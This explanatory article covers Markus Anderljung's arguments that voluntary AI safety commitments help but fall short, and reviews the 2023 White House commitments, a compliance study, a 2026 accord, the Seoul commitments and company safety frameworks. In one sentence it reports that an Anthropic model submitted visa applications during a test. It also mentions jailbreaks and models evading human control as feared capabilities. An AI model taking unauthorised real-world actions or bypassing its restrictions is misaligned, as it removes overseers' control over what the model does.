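# Markus Anderljung on voluntary commitments and industry self-governance of frontier AI

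## Why Anderljung thinks self-regulation helps but is not enough

Markus Anderljung is Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation formerly part of the University of Oxford. He also spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on how Britain should regulate AI, according to his GovAI staff profile, *Markus Anderljung*. Since 2023 he has argued that voluntary safety measures by AI companies are a useful first step, and that governments will have to follow them with binding rules. He made this argument in July 2023 in a white paper with 23 co-authors and in a podcast interview, where he spoke for himself and went further than the paper.

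The argument is about frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often arranged by a government, with no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Self-regulation is broader and covers any rules that a company or an industry sets and checks itself, alone or through an industry body, including the safety frameworks in which AI companies have since published how they will handle severe risks. Standards are detailed specifications of good practice. Anderljung gives the example of frozen food, where the law requires a safe meal and a standard specifies the storeroom temperature. A company may follow a standard by choice or because a law requires it. External scrutiny means that people outside a company, such as auditors, examine its models or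 safety practices. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before developing or deploying certain models.

### The white paper's argument

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* and deliberately included the word "could" in the definition. In mid-2023 they did not think any released model had the capabilities they feared, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control, but they thought the next generation might. A regulator that waited for proof would act too late, so they suggested identifying models in advance by the amount of computation used to train them, with 10^26 operations as a possible threshold. They also admitted their definition was too loose to write into law.

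Three problems make such models hard to govern. One is that a developer cannot know beforehand what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it notes that researchers dispute how real such jumps are. Testing cannot reveal every ability, because nobody can try every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For instance, it took people a while to notice that models do much better on many problems when asked to reason step by step.

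Deploying a model safely is also difficult, because a developer that knows about a dangerous ability may still fail to stop people from using it. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The harm in a request also often depends on facts that the developer cannot see. In the interview, Anderljung described a colleague who got GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to draft a deceptive email aimed at a particular politician. The colleague had truthfully told the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks, but a criminal could have told it the same thing.

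Frontier models also spread, which the paper calls the proliferation problem. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished model is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. They may get it because the developer releases it openly, a rival reproduces it, or somebody steals it. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on public websites within a week.

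These difficulties compound when a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and users discover months later that it can do something dangerous. By then, nobody can recall the copies outside the company's control. Anderljung and his co-authors conclude that rules about how people use AI will come too late for some of the worst harms, and that regulation must also cover development and the decision to release.

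So far this is a case for somebody to step in early, and in principle a careful company could do that itself by testing thoroughly, inviting outsiders in and holding a model back. The paper proposes a regime built on standards, visibility for regulators and compliance, and in each of these voluntary action comes first. Developers pilot safety practices, which can become standards and eventually law. Regulators can begin by inviting companies to disclose information about their models, and later require disclosure, commission audits and protect whistleblowers. Compliance options range from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can fine companies or bar them from the market, to licences.

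According to section 3.3.1 of the paper, governments can speed up self-regulation by setting up voluntary schemes and encouraging outside bodies that can assess whether companies comply. Such schemes give an industry a common baseline and build organisational capacity that formal rules will need later. Regulators commonly draw on this kind of private expertise. European product-safety law, for example, has relied on standards for its technical detail since the 1980s. Even so, the paper argues that self-regulation "alone will likely be insufficient" for frontier models, and probably for the best models of 2023 as well.

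Later historical work supports the view that self-regulation helps. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. But the white paper lists air travel and power generation among the industries that operate under government permission. These consortia worked alongside licensing, so their record gives little idea of how voluntary bodies would do alone.

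The paper gives less support for its claim that self-regulation is not enough. Those two paragraphs do not explain why companies would fall short or cite an industry in which self-regulation failed. The number of authors may be part of the reason. The paper lists 24, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note on its first page, being listed "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", so Anderljung does not necessarily agree with every sentence. He wrote a shorter text, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, with only Schuett and Trager, and none of the three lists a company affiliation. They write there that self-regulation is "unlikely to provide sufficient protection", and they call it "healthy" for readers to suspect that the company authors had tilted the longer paper towards industry.

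### Competition, customers and licences

The source for Anderljung's reasons is his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published on 10 July 2023. He told her that he would mostly summarise the paper but would also say things that some co-authors disagreed with.

Anderljung expected self-regulation to help but fall short, because "competitive pressures will disincentivise companies from acting responsibly". A company that spends extra months on testing bears the loss from the delay, while a less careful rival gets to market first. He thought this pressure was growing as frontier AI turned from research into a product line for Google and Microsoft, which he expected to be "at each other's throats". The success of ChatGPT was also drawing in more money and competitors. He suggested that competition can do good, as when it pushed states to educate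 people and give them jobs during the Industrial Revolution. But he feared that competition in AI would reward whoever built new systems fastest and handed the most tasks over to them, even without understanding what those systems would do.

The rest of his position depends on this point. If he is right, the good intentions of a company's leaders do not guarantee much, because a promise that is easy to keep this year may be much harder to keep once a rival pulls ahead. But this was a forecast. He named no AI company that had dropped a safety practice because of a competitor, and the forecast does not rule out a market that rewards caution.

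Customers might supply that reward. When Rodriguez asked Anderljung what would make a company submit to outside examination, he said that buyers may trust an independent auditor more than they trust the seller. He imagined certificates for safe models, and he pointed to news stories about chatbots giving dreadful advice to vulnerable users, which can lead parents to choose a different product. Food companies often follow voluntary standards for much the same reason. Rodriguez objected that she accepts terms and conditions without reading them. Anderljung largely conceded the point and guessed that pressure from customers would count for something but "won't be enough". He did not say exactly why. One possible explanation is that innovation can impose "negative externalities" on society, as the white paper notes. The victims of a biological attack need not be anybody's customers, so buyers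 have much less reason to pay for protection against such a rare disaster than to avoid a chatbot that insults them.

His remedy is licensing, but the white paper says that licences are warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and that imposing them on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The three-author summary leaves open whether a licensing regime would be "both warranted and feasible right now". In the interview he said that he felt "pretty confident" about a regime of this kind, while other authors were less certain. In his favourite version, a company would need one licence to be a frontier developer at all and another to deploy each frontier model. It would probably also need one to train a new model, though he was less sure of that.

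He compared licensing to aviation, where a manufacturer submits its documents to the regulator, and the regulator checks them and may send in independent experts before the aircraft carries passengers. The caseload would be small, since by his count companies were deploying fewer than a dozen frontier systems a year. The conditions of a licence would resemble the practices the white paper already recommends to companies: assessing the risks before release, letting outsiders check the assessment, using the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and monitoring it afterwards. Under licensing, a regulator could also block the release. He also mentioned limits on how far a developer may scale up from the last model it had shown to be safe, and inspectors who sit in on company meetings, as bank supervisors sometimes do.

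Critics of licensing say that it stifles experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, attribute this complaint to people who would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models. They themselves propose rules for large developers instead of for particular models or uses. Anderljung would also license developers, but he would require a licence for each deployment as well. He replied to the charge of heavy-handedness that such a regime looks extreme compared with the treatment of ordinary software, but normal compared with that of a new aircraft or power station.

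Some company leaders seemed to agree with him. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly asked for regulation, which Anderljung called "quite unusual". He offered two explanations. Regulation sets a minimum standard for every company, so a careful company need not fear that a careless one will overtake it. He also thought that some of these leaders sincerely believed AI to be important and dangerous. The first explanation supports his case, because a chief executive who asks for a legal minimum is partly admitting that the company cannot maintain its standards on its own. The second is harder to assess, because it rests on his impression of people he talks to and he works in a field close to these companies.

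He trusted firms in general less. His "cynical take" was that companies usually fight regulation "tooth and nail" until they think it is coming, and then welcome it, perhaps because that makes it easier to influence the details. He thought attitudes among frontier companies might change as Google and Microsoft gained influence there, but found it hard to tell. On this view, a government can't predict much about how a company will respond to a specific bill from its support for regulation in principle.

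### What fifty testers could do

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outsiders red-team it, which means they tried to make it do things OpenAI didn't want it to do. No law required this, so it is a fair example of what self-regulation could achieve at the time. Anderljung estimated that the effort involved about 50 people over six months and called it "pretty good, but also not good enough". He expected the same effort to be "woefully inadequate" for more capable models, and said it probably was for GPT-4 too.

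According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and gave them early versions of the model to test, along with versions that had some safeguards. The company acknowledges that its choice of testers introduced biases and that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

Self-regulation is not enough partly because red teaming can give only partial assurance. If skilled people try hard to get dangerous help from a model and fail, that is some evidence that the model cannot provide it. But another prompt might still work, and after release the number of people trying goes from dozens to millions. More testers with more time and more varied skills would give more assurance, and a company could arrange that voluntarily.

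It is harder for a company to make itself accountable. Anderljung wanted outsiders involved partly for their expertise and partly because he thought decisions about frontier models were too consequential for the developer to make alone. Later that year, in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed six requirements for effective external scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. By that list, the GPT-4 exercise did reasonably well on access and expertise. It was weakest on independence, since OpenAI picked the testers and had no legal obligation to act on their findings.

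### Capture and timing

In the interview, Anderljung also discussed two objections to binding rules. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Anderljung traced this danger to regulators who do not understand frontier AI. They will consult or hire the people who build it, who may steer them towards requirements that those builders can easily meet and their competitors cannot. The white paper adds that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

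He took this concern seriously but thought it "a bit overblown". Nearly all regulation raises barriers to entry, he argued, and what matters is whether the industry can bend the rules so far that society would be better off without them. He doubted that this happens often. When it does, he said, people can notice and respond, as they did when American boards that set electricity prices filled up with people from the industry (a history he admitted to not knowing well). He suggested open rule-making with many outside participants, and waiting periods for people who move between regulator and company. He also thought capture would be harder if several agencies shared enforcement and if injured people could sue developers, though he did not believe lawsuits would be enough on their own.

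These safeguards might not hold in an industry where so few people understand the technology, but that is a weak argument for self-regulation. Capture is bad because companies end up writing their own rules, and self-regulation lets them do that from the start.

He found the objection about timing harder to answer. If governments write rules too early, they may lock in bad standards, and he agreed that regulators often find requirements hard to change, though he could not think of a good example. He worried in particular that the standards of 2023 would be too weak for later risks. Nobody yet had a reliable set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so a licensing law could only require developers to work out what might be dangerous and do their best to check. Such a vague law would let a company get by with poor tests. He proposed keeping the law general and the details adjustable, either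 by referring to technical standards that expert bodies revise or by letting the regulator update the requirements itself.

Anderljung said that he would put such a regime in place at once if he could. But when he considered a choice between having it for certain that day and having it for certain a year later, he answered, "Maybe I would say a year from now, but I'm not confident." The two statements are compatible, since in practice nobody can guarantee that a postponed law will ever pass. His answer shows that he thought there was still much to learn about testing, and much of that learning would have to happen inside companies that no law yet required to do it. Eleven days after the interview came out, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven of these companies, as Ee and O'Brien describe in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

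## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety that the Biden administration had brokered. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies' record of keeping these commitments is a good test of Anderljung's view that voluntary measures help but are not enough.

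### What the companies promised

The companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team major new models before release. Under the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, testers would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The companies would also share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards.

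The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to employees who needed it and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. They would offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would also develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model covering its abilities, limitations and safety tests. The last two commitments, which are looser, are to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

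Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July version covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore didn't require a company to test a new model that was only on a par with GPT-4. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best, so a company behind the frontier would also have to test its next flagship. Neither version covered models already on the market.

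The companies said that they intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They treated voluntary action as a stage before regulation, much as Anderljung did. But the text sets no date for regulation and assigns nobody to check compliance in the meantime. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, described some of the commitments as calling for "third-party oversight". That description was too strong, because each company would design its own testing programme and choose the experts.

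### What Anderljung said about them

Anderljung does not seem to have published an assessment of the commitments in his own name. The closest is a January 2024 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, which he wrote with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and a co-author of the white paper. They mention the commitments in a single sentence, as one sign of growing agreement that the most advanced AI needs special attention, and do not discuss the eight promises individually. Their praise and criticism concern self-regulation in general and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

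They praised self-regulation as a "welcome and useful first step" and urged companies to adopt safety practices without waiting for a law. They also approved of the executive order's reporting rules, which required a developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about its plans, its protections against theft and the results of its red teaming. They thought these rules might improve companies' behaviour as well as inform officials, because a company would rather be able to answer yes when the government asks whether it follows a recognised standard.

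Anderljung and Korinek thought the commitments mainly lacked public authority. They wrote that an apartment building got more public oversight than a frontier model. If the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do. Companies were also deciding for themselves how much risk was acceptable, and Anderljung and Korinek wanted governments, outside experts and the affected public to have a part in that decision. For the riskiest systems, they suggested that the developer should have to make a "safety case" to persuade a regulator that its model was safe enough. They also repeated the white paper's call for penalties and possibly licences.

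Their one new piece of evidence that self-regulation falls short was the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him within days. They did not explain what it proved. It suggests that a company's internal checks can fail under pressure, but it had no direct connection with the eight commitments.

The article also lists practices that companies should adopt immediately. Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside scrutiny and strong information security are both on that list and in the commitments. But Anderljung and Korinek also wanted companies to promise not to deploy models that posed unacceptable risks, and to repeat their risk assessments when important new information emerged after release. The commitments include neither promise, so a company could release a model that its own tests showed helped people make weapons without breaking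 any of the eight.

Anderljung's colleagues noticed the same gap earlier. Ee and O'Brien, writing for GovAI in their own names, pointed out that the commitments did not say how red-team results would affect a decision to release. They also asked whether the commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank where Anderljung was an adjunct fellow, annotated the announcement in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in the line about releasing weights "only when intended", since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Tim Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had kept their promises. None of these comments is Anderljung's, although he and Korinek did urge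 "great restraint" in open-sourcing frontier models.

Anderljung and Korinek had also appeared together on the ChinaTalk podcast, in an episode that CNAS's *Can AI Be Governed?* (2023) dates to 26 October 2023. Lawfare's show notes describe the topic as the need for regulation and oversight of frontier models and do not mention the commitments.

### Reporting as a remedy

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses the lack of any way to see what companies were doing. The paper, which Anderljung wrote with nine others, two of them at Google DeepMind, cites the White House commitments as a sign of progress on sharing safety information and then proposes a much fuller system.

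Developers would report three kinds of information. They would share details of development and deployment, such as current and upcoming training runs, only with government, because competitors could exploit them. They would share information about risks and harms with government, other participating developers and independent experts. This would include test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and safety incidents, including near misses. The same recipients would get information about mitigations, such as safeguards, security standards and internal review procedures. These categories overlap. For example, a new method for controlling a model's behaviour is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

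A company might choose not to report information because doing so could reveal trade secrets, embarrass the company or help someone suing it, and because its competitors might not report anything. For a voluntary system, Kolt and colleagues suggest hiding a developer's name from other companies and experts where possible, though not from trusted government bodies. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. Developers could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

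Reciprocity gives a company a reason to join, but it works best among companies that know similar amounts about the risks, because the company that knows most has the least to learn from the others' reports. The deposit would also require somebody to judge companies' good faith, and an arrangement that lets an outside body keep a company's money is already some way towards regulation.

Anderljung and his co-authors expect voluntary reporting to help prepare for mandatory reporting. Developers could start by reporting more than the law requires, and governments could then write into regulation the features that work. A law could fund the staff needed to understand the reports, penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and have approved auditors look for it. It could also protect companies from liability arising from their participation, since a duty to disclose test results may tempt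 a company to test less thoroughly. But Anderljung and Korinek also regard lawsuits as an important tool, so this protection would have to cover reporting without excusing the harm that a company reports.

The paper sets no date or trigger for the change from voluntary to mandatory. Its main American example was Biden's executive order, which the government later rescinded. The voluntary commitments were never formally withdrawn, so they outlasted the binding rule, an outcome that Anderljung's sequence of voluntary steps followed by law does not account for. But an executive order is easier to undo than the legislation he wanted.

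### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

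| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.4% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7% |
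| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3%. (The September group's listed scores average slightly less than the paper reports, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%, according to the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, which is too high to match the individual scores. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored points for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Kolt and colleagues' proposal depends on such sharing, but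 the other 14 companies had shown no sign of it.

The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated content, but many companies got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 83.9%. Every company published its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. OpenAI, the top scorer, got no point for reporting its models' limitations.

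These results fit Anderljung's expectation that voluntary measures would not be enough, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, so a company may have done the work without announcing it. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to disclose how they met the other commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. Some promises also made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. But the scoring was lenient in places. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

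The study also cannot show that the commitments did any good. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, well above the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already matched the text better. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. A single set of scores cannot show whether competition was wearing standards down, as Anderljung had feared. The finding that is hardest to explain away is that the commitments' design still left outsiders unable to tell, eighteen months after the first companies signed, whether those companies had kept their word.

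### The 2026 accord

President Trump's administration returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX in later reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here simply means AI.

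The accord came after a series of security incidents. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, set off the latest push for safety and led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Anderljung had no such case to point to in 2023, although Duball does not say whether competition was why the executives wanted faster testing.

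The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no dates, but the companies accepted some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates. The accord's provisions for checking compliance compare with those of 2023 as follows.

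| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside examination | Red teaming with independent experts | An external auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Internal checks | No body to review compliance | A safety monitoring team by 31 December; a board committee that aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Technical controls | No deadlines | A roadmap by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January |
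| Penalty | None | None announced |

The accord is easier to check than its predecessor because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The earlier commitment to "empower" safety teams gave no way to tell when a company had done enough. But as Stan notes, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which leaves the problem of independence that affected OpenAI's choice of testers for GPT-4. Anderljung does not appear to have commented publicly on the accord.

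Officials have also begun to press for the kind of reporting that Kolt and colleagues proposed. In October a new federal task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force later agreed the December and January deadlines with the signatories.

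It is unclear whether the accord will lead to binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, while Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. For now, the accord provides no penalty if an auditor finds a serious lapse at one of the six companies.

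## The Seoul commitments and companies' safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to deploy models that posed unacceptable risks, as Anderljung and Korinek had asked them to in January. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks reach set levels.

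In 2024, Anderljung wrote two papers with GovAI colleagues about what safety frameworks need, and both discuss the Seoul commitments. Neither paper has a co-author from an AI company. Anderljung does not appear to have commented on the commitments in his own name.

### What the companies agreed

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by March 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

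Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". It would assess its models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and check how close each model was to a threshold. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

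The Seoul commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They may withhold commercially sensitive details. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their risks, so a company could meet this requirement by stating that it involves no outsiders.

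Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the commitments on the day they came out. But he complained in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people gave almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

### How a framework works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest framework. It relies on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. In the May 2025 version, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

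Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against this threshold before releasing it that month. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. According to the model's system card, those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as the others. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. Under the policy, that was enough to require the next level of safeguards, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block help with such weapons, and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights.

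The company decided what it would do before it saw the results, and it followed through although no law required it to. But it also set the threshold, ran the trial and decided what "significantly" meant.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold directly defines how much danger is acceptable, by limiting the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a month after the summit. The Seoul text allows both, but companies were mostly choosing capability thresholds, and the three researchers thought it unclear whether these kept risk acceptable.

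A model's capability is only part of the risk it poses. The danger from a model that can explain how to make a pathogen also depends on how many people want to make one, whether they can get access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, and a company may unintentionally tolerate far more risk in one field than in another.

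Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

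Frontier AI companies cannot yet estimate risk nearly as well. They have little data on past incidents, so they must rely on models and expert judgement, which are unreliable for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers have a limited understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

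A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would delay a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different assessors different stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, so that no single assessor can steer the overall estimate. This makes manipulation harder, but errors can still compound. If an attack has five stages and each assessor's estimate of the chance of success is half what it should be, the combined estimate will be too low by a factor of 32.

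Even with a perfect risk estimate, somebody would have to decide how much risk to accept, and regulators disagree about this. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. For AI, somebody would also have to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines, and decide how cautious to be when both are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set these limits.

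For now, the three would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. They recommend three steps:

1. Define how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
3. Work out at what level of ability the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards, and use that to help set the capability threshold.

Risk estimates would inform the company's decisions but not determine them, and the company could give them more weight as they improve. This is sensible, but an estimate too unreliable to settle whether to release a model is also an unreliable basis for a capability threshold. The method's main benefit is that a company has to state how much risk it is accepting, which lets other people object.

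The paper also describes a problem relevant to Anderljung's argument about competition. If a company measures only the risk its model adds to what already exists, and counts models its rivals have released or that it expects them to release, its own model will seem to add little. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Grading the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way for outsiders to judge a framework as a whole, using seven criteria divided into 21 indicators.

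| Criterion | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
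| Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do their jobs? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework? | Expert review, implementation audits |

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches what is at stake. A C means the framework meets the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F means almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework that failed on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for getting an A on everything else.

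They suggest doing the grading by survey, Delphi study or audit. A survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20, would take the fewest resources. In a Delphi study, the experts would also read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades, although some might defer to the most eminent participants. Auditors could learn the most, since they would see confidential information and interview staff, but they would depend on the company's cooperation.

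Alaga and colleagues graded only made-up frameworks, so the assessment below is not theirs. It illustrates how three of their criteria might apply to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which later versions have replaced.

- **Robustness: B.** Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before it was sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them, which is a safety margin. It also combined classifiers with better security, so one failure need not be disastrous.
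- **Credibility: C.** The policy is based on a plausible route to disaster, and Anthropic tested part of it by experiment. But a written plan is weak evidence that somebody could carry it out, and the policy does not say what increase in the chance of an attack would be acceptable.
- **External scrutiny: D.** The policy provided for periodic outside reviews of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. But Anthropic would commission them, and nobody outside the company had to approve a change to the policy.

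Another grader could easily move each of these up or down by a grade. Alaga and colleagues admit that their criteria are hard to measure and that few people have the expertise to apply them. The rubric can also help a company find weaknesses, but it doesn't explain how to fix them.

They do see value in frameworks. A company that publishes one has to say which disasters it is worried about, how it will look for warning signs and what it will do if it finds them. Public grades could push companies to compete on safety, because many of them want to look responsible. Grading would also give regulators practice for a time when the law requires frameworks.

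But Alaga and colleagues expected the first version of any framework to be insufficient. There was no common standard for acceptable risk, and the science linking test results to real-world danger was young. Companies might also exaggerate how good their frameworks were, and even a company that sincerely wanted to be careful might have blind spots. Alaga and colleagues concluded that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate, with help from academics and civil society.

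### Companies that write their own tests

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, criticizes voluntary commitments more harshly, arguing that companies decide what counts as safe, test their own models, interpret the results and can rewrite the policy afterwards. Rost compared voluntary commitments, including Seoul and the companies' frameworks, with five other ways of governing AI or comparable risks, and rated each on six requirements from political theory. The voluntary commitments failed four requirements, the worst result of any approach. On accountability, Rost concluded that outsiders cannot adequately see what a company does, make it justify itself or impose consequences.

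Rost made all these ratings alone, and another analyst might rate the companies more favorably. Rost acknowledges that these companies have invested more in safety than any law required. Anthropic's policy and system card let readers compare what it promised with what it reported, although those readers could not make it do anything. The claim that nobody outside can check anything therefore goes too far in Anthropic's case.

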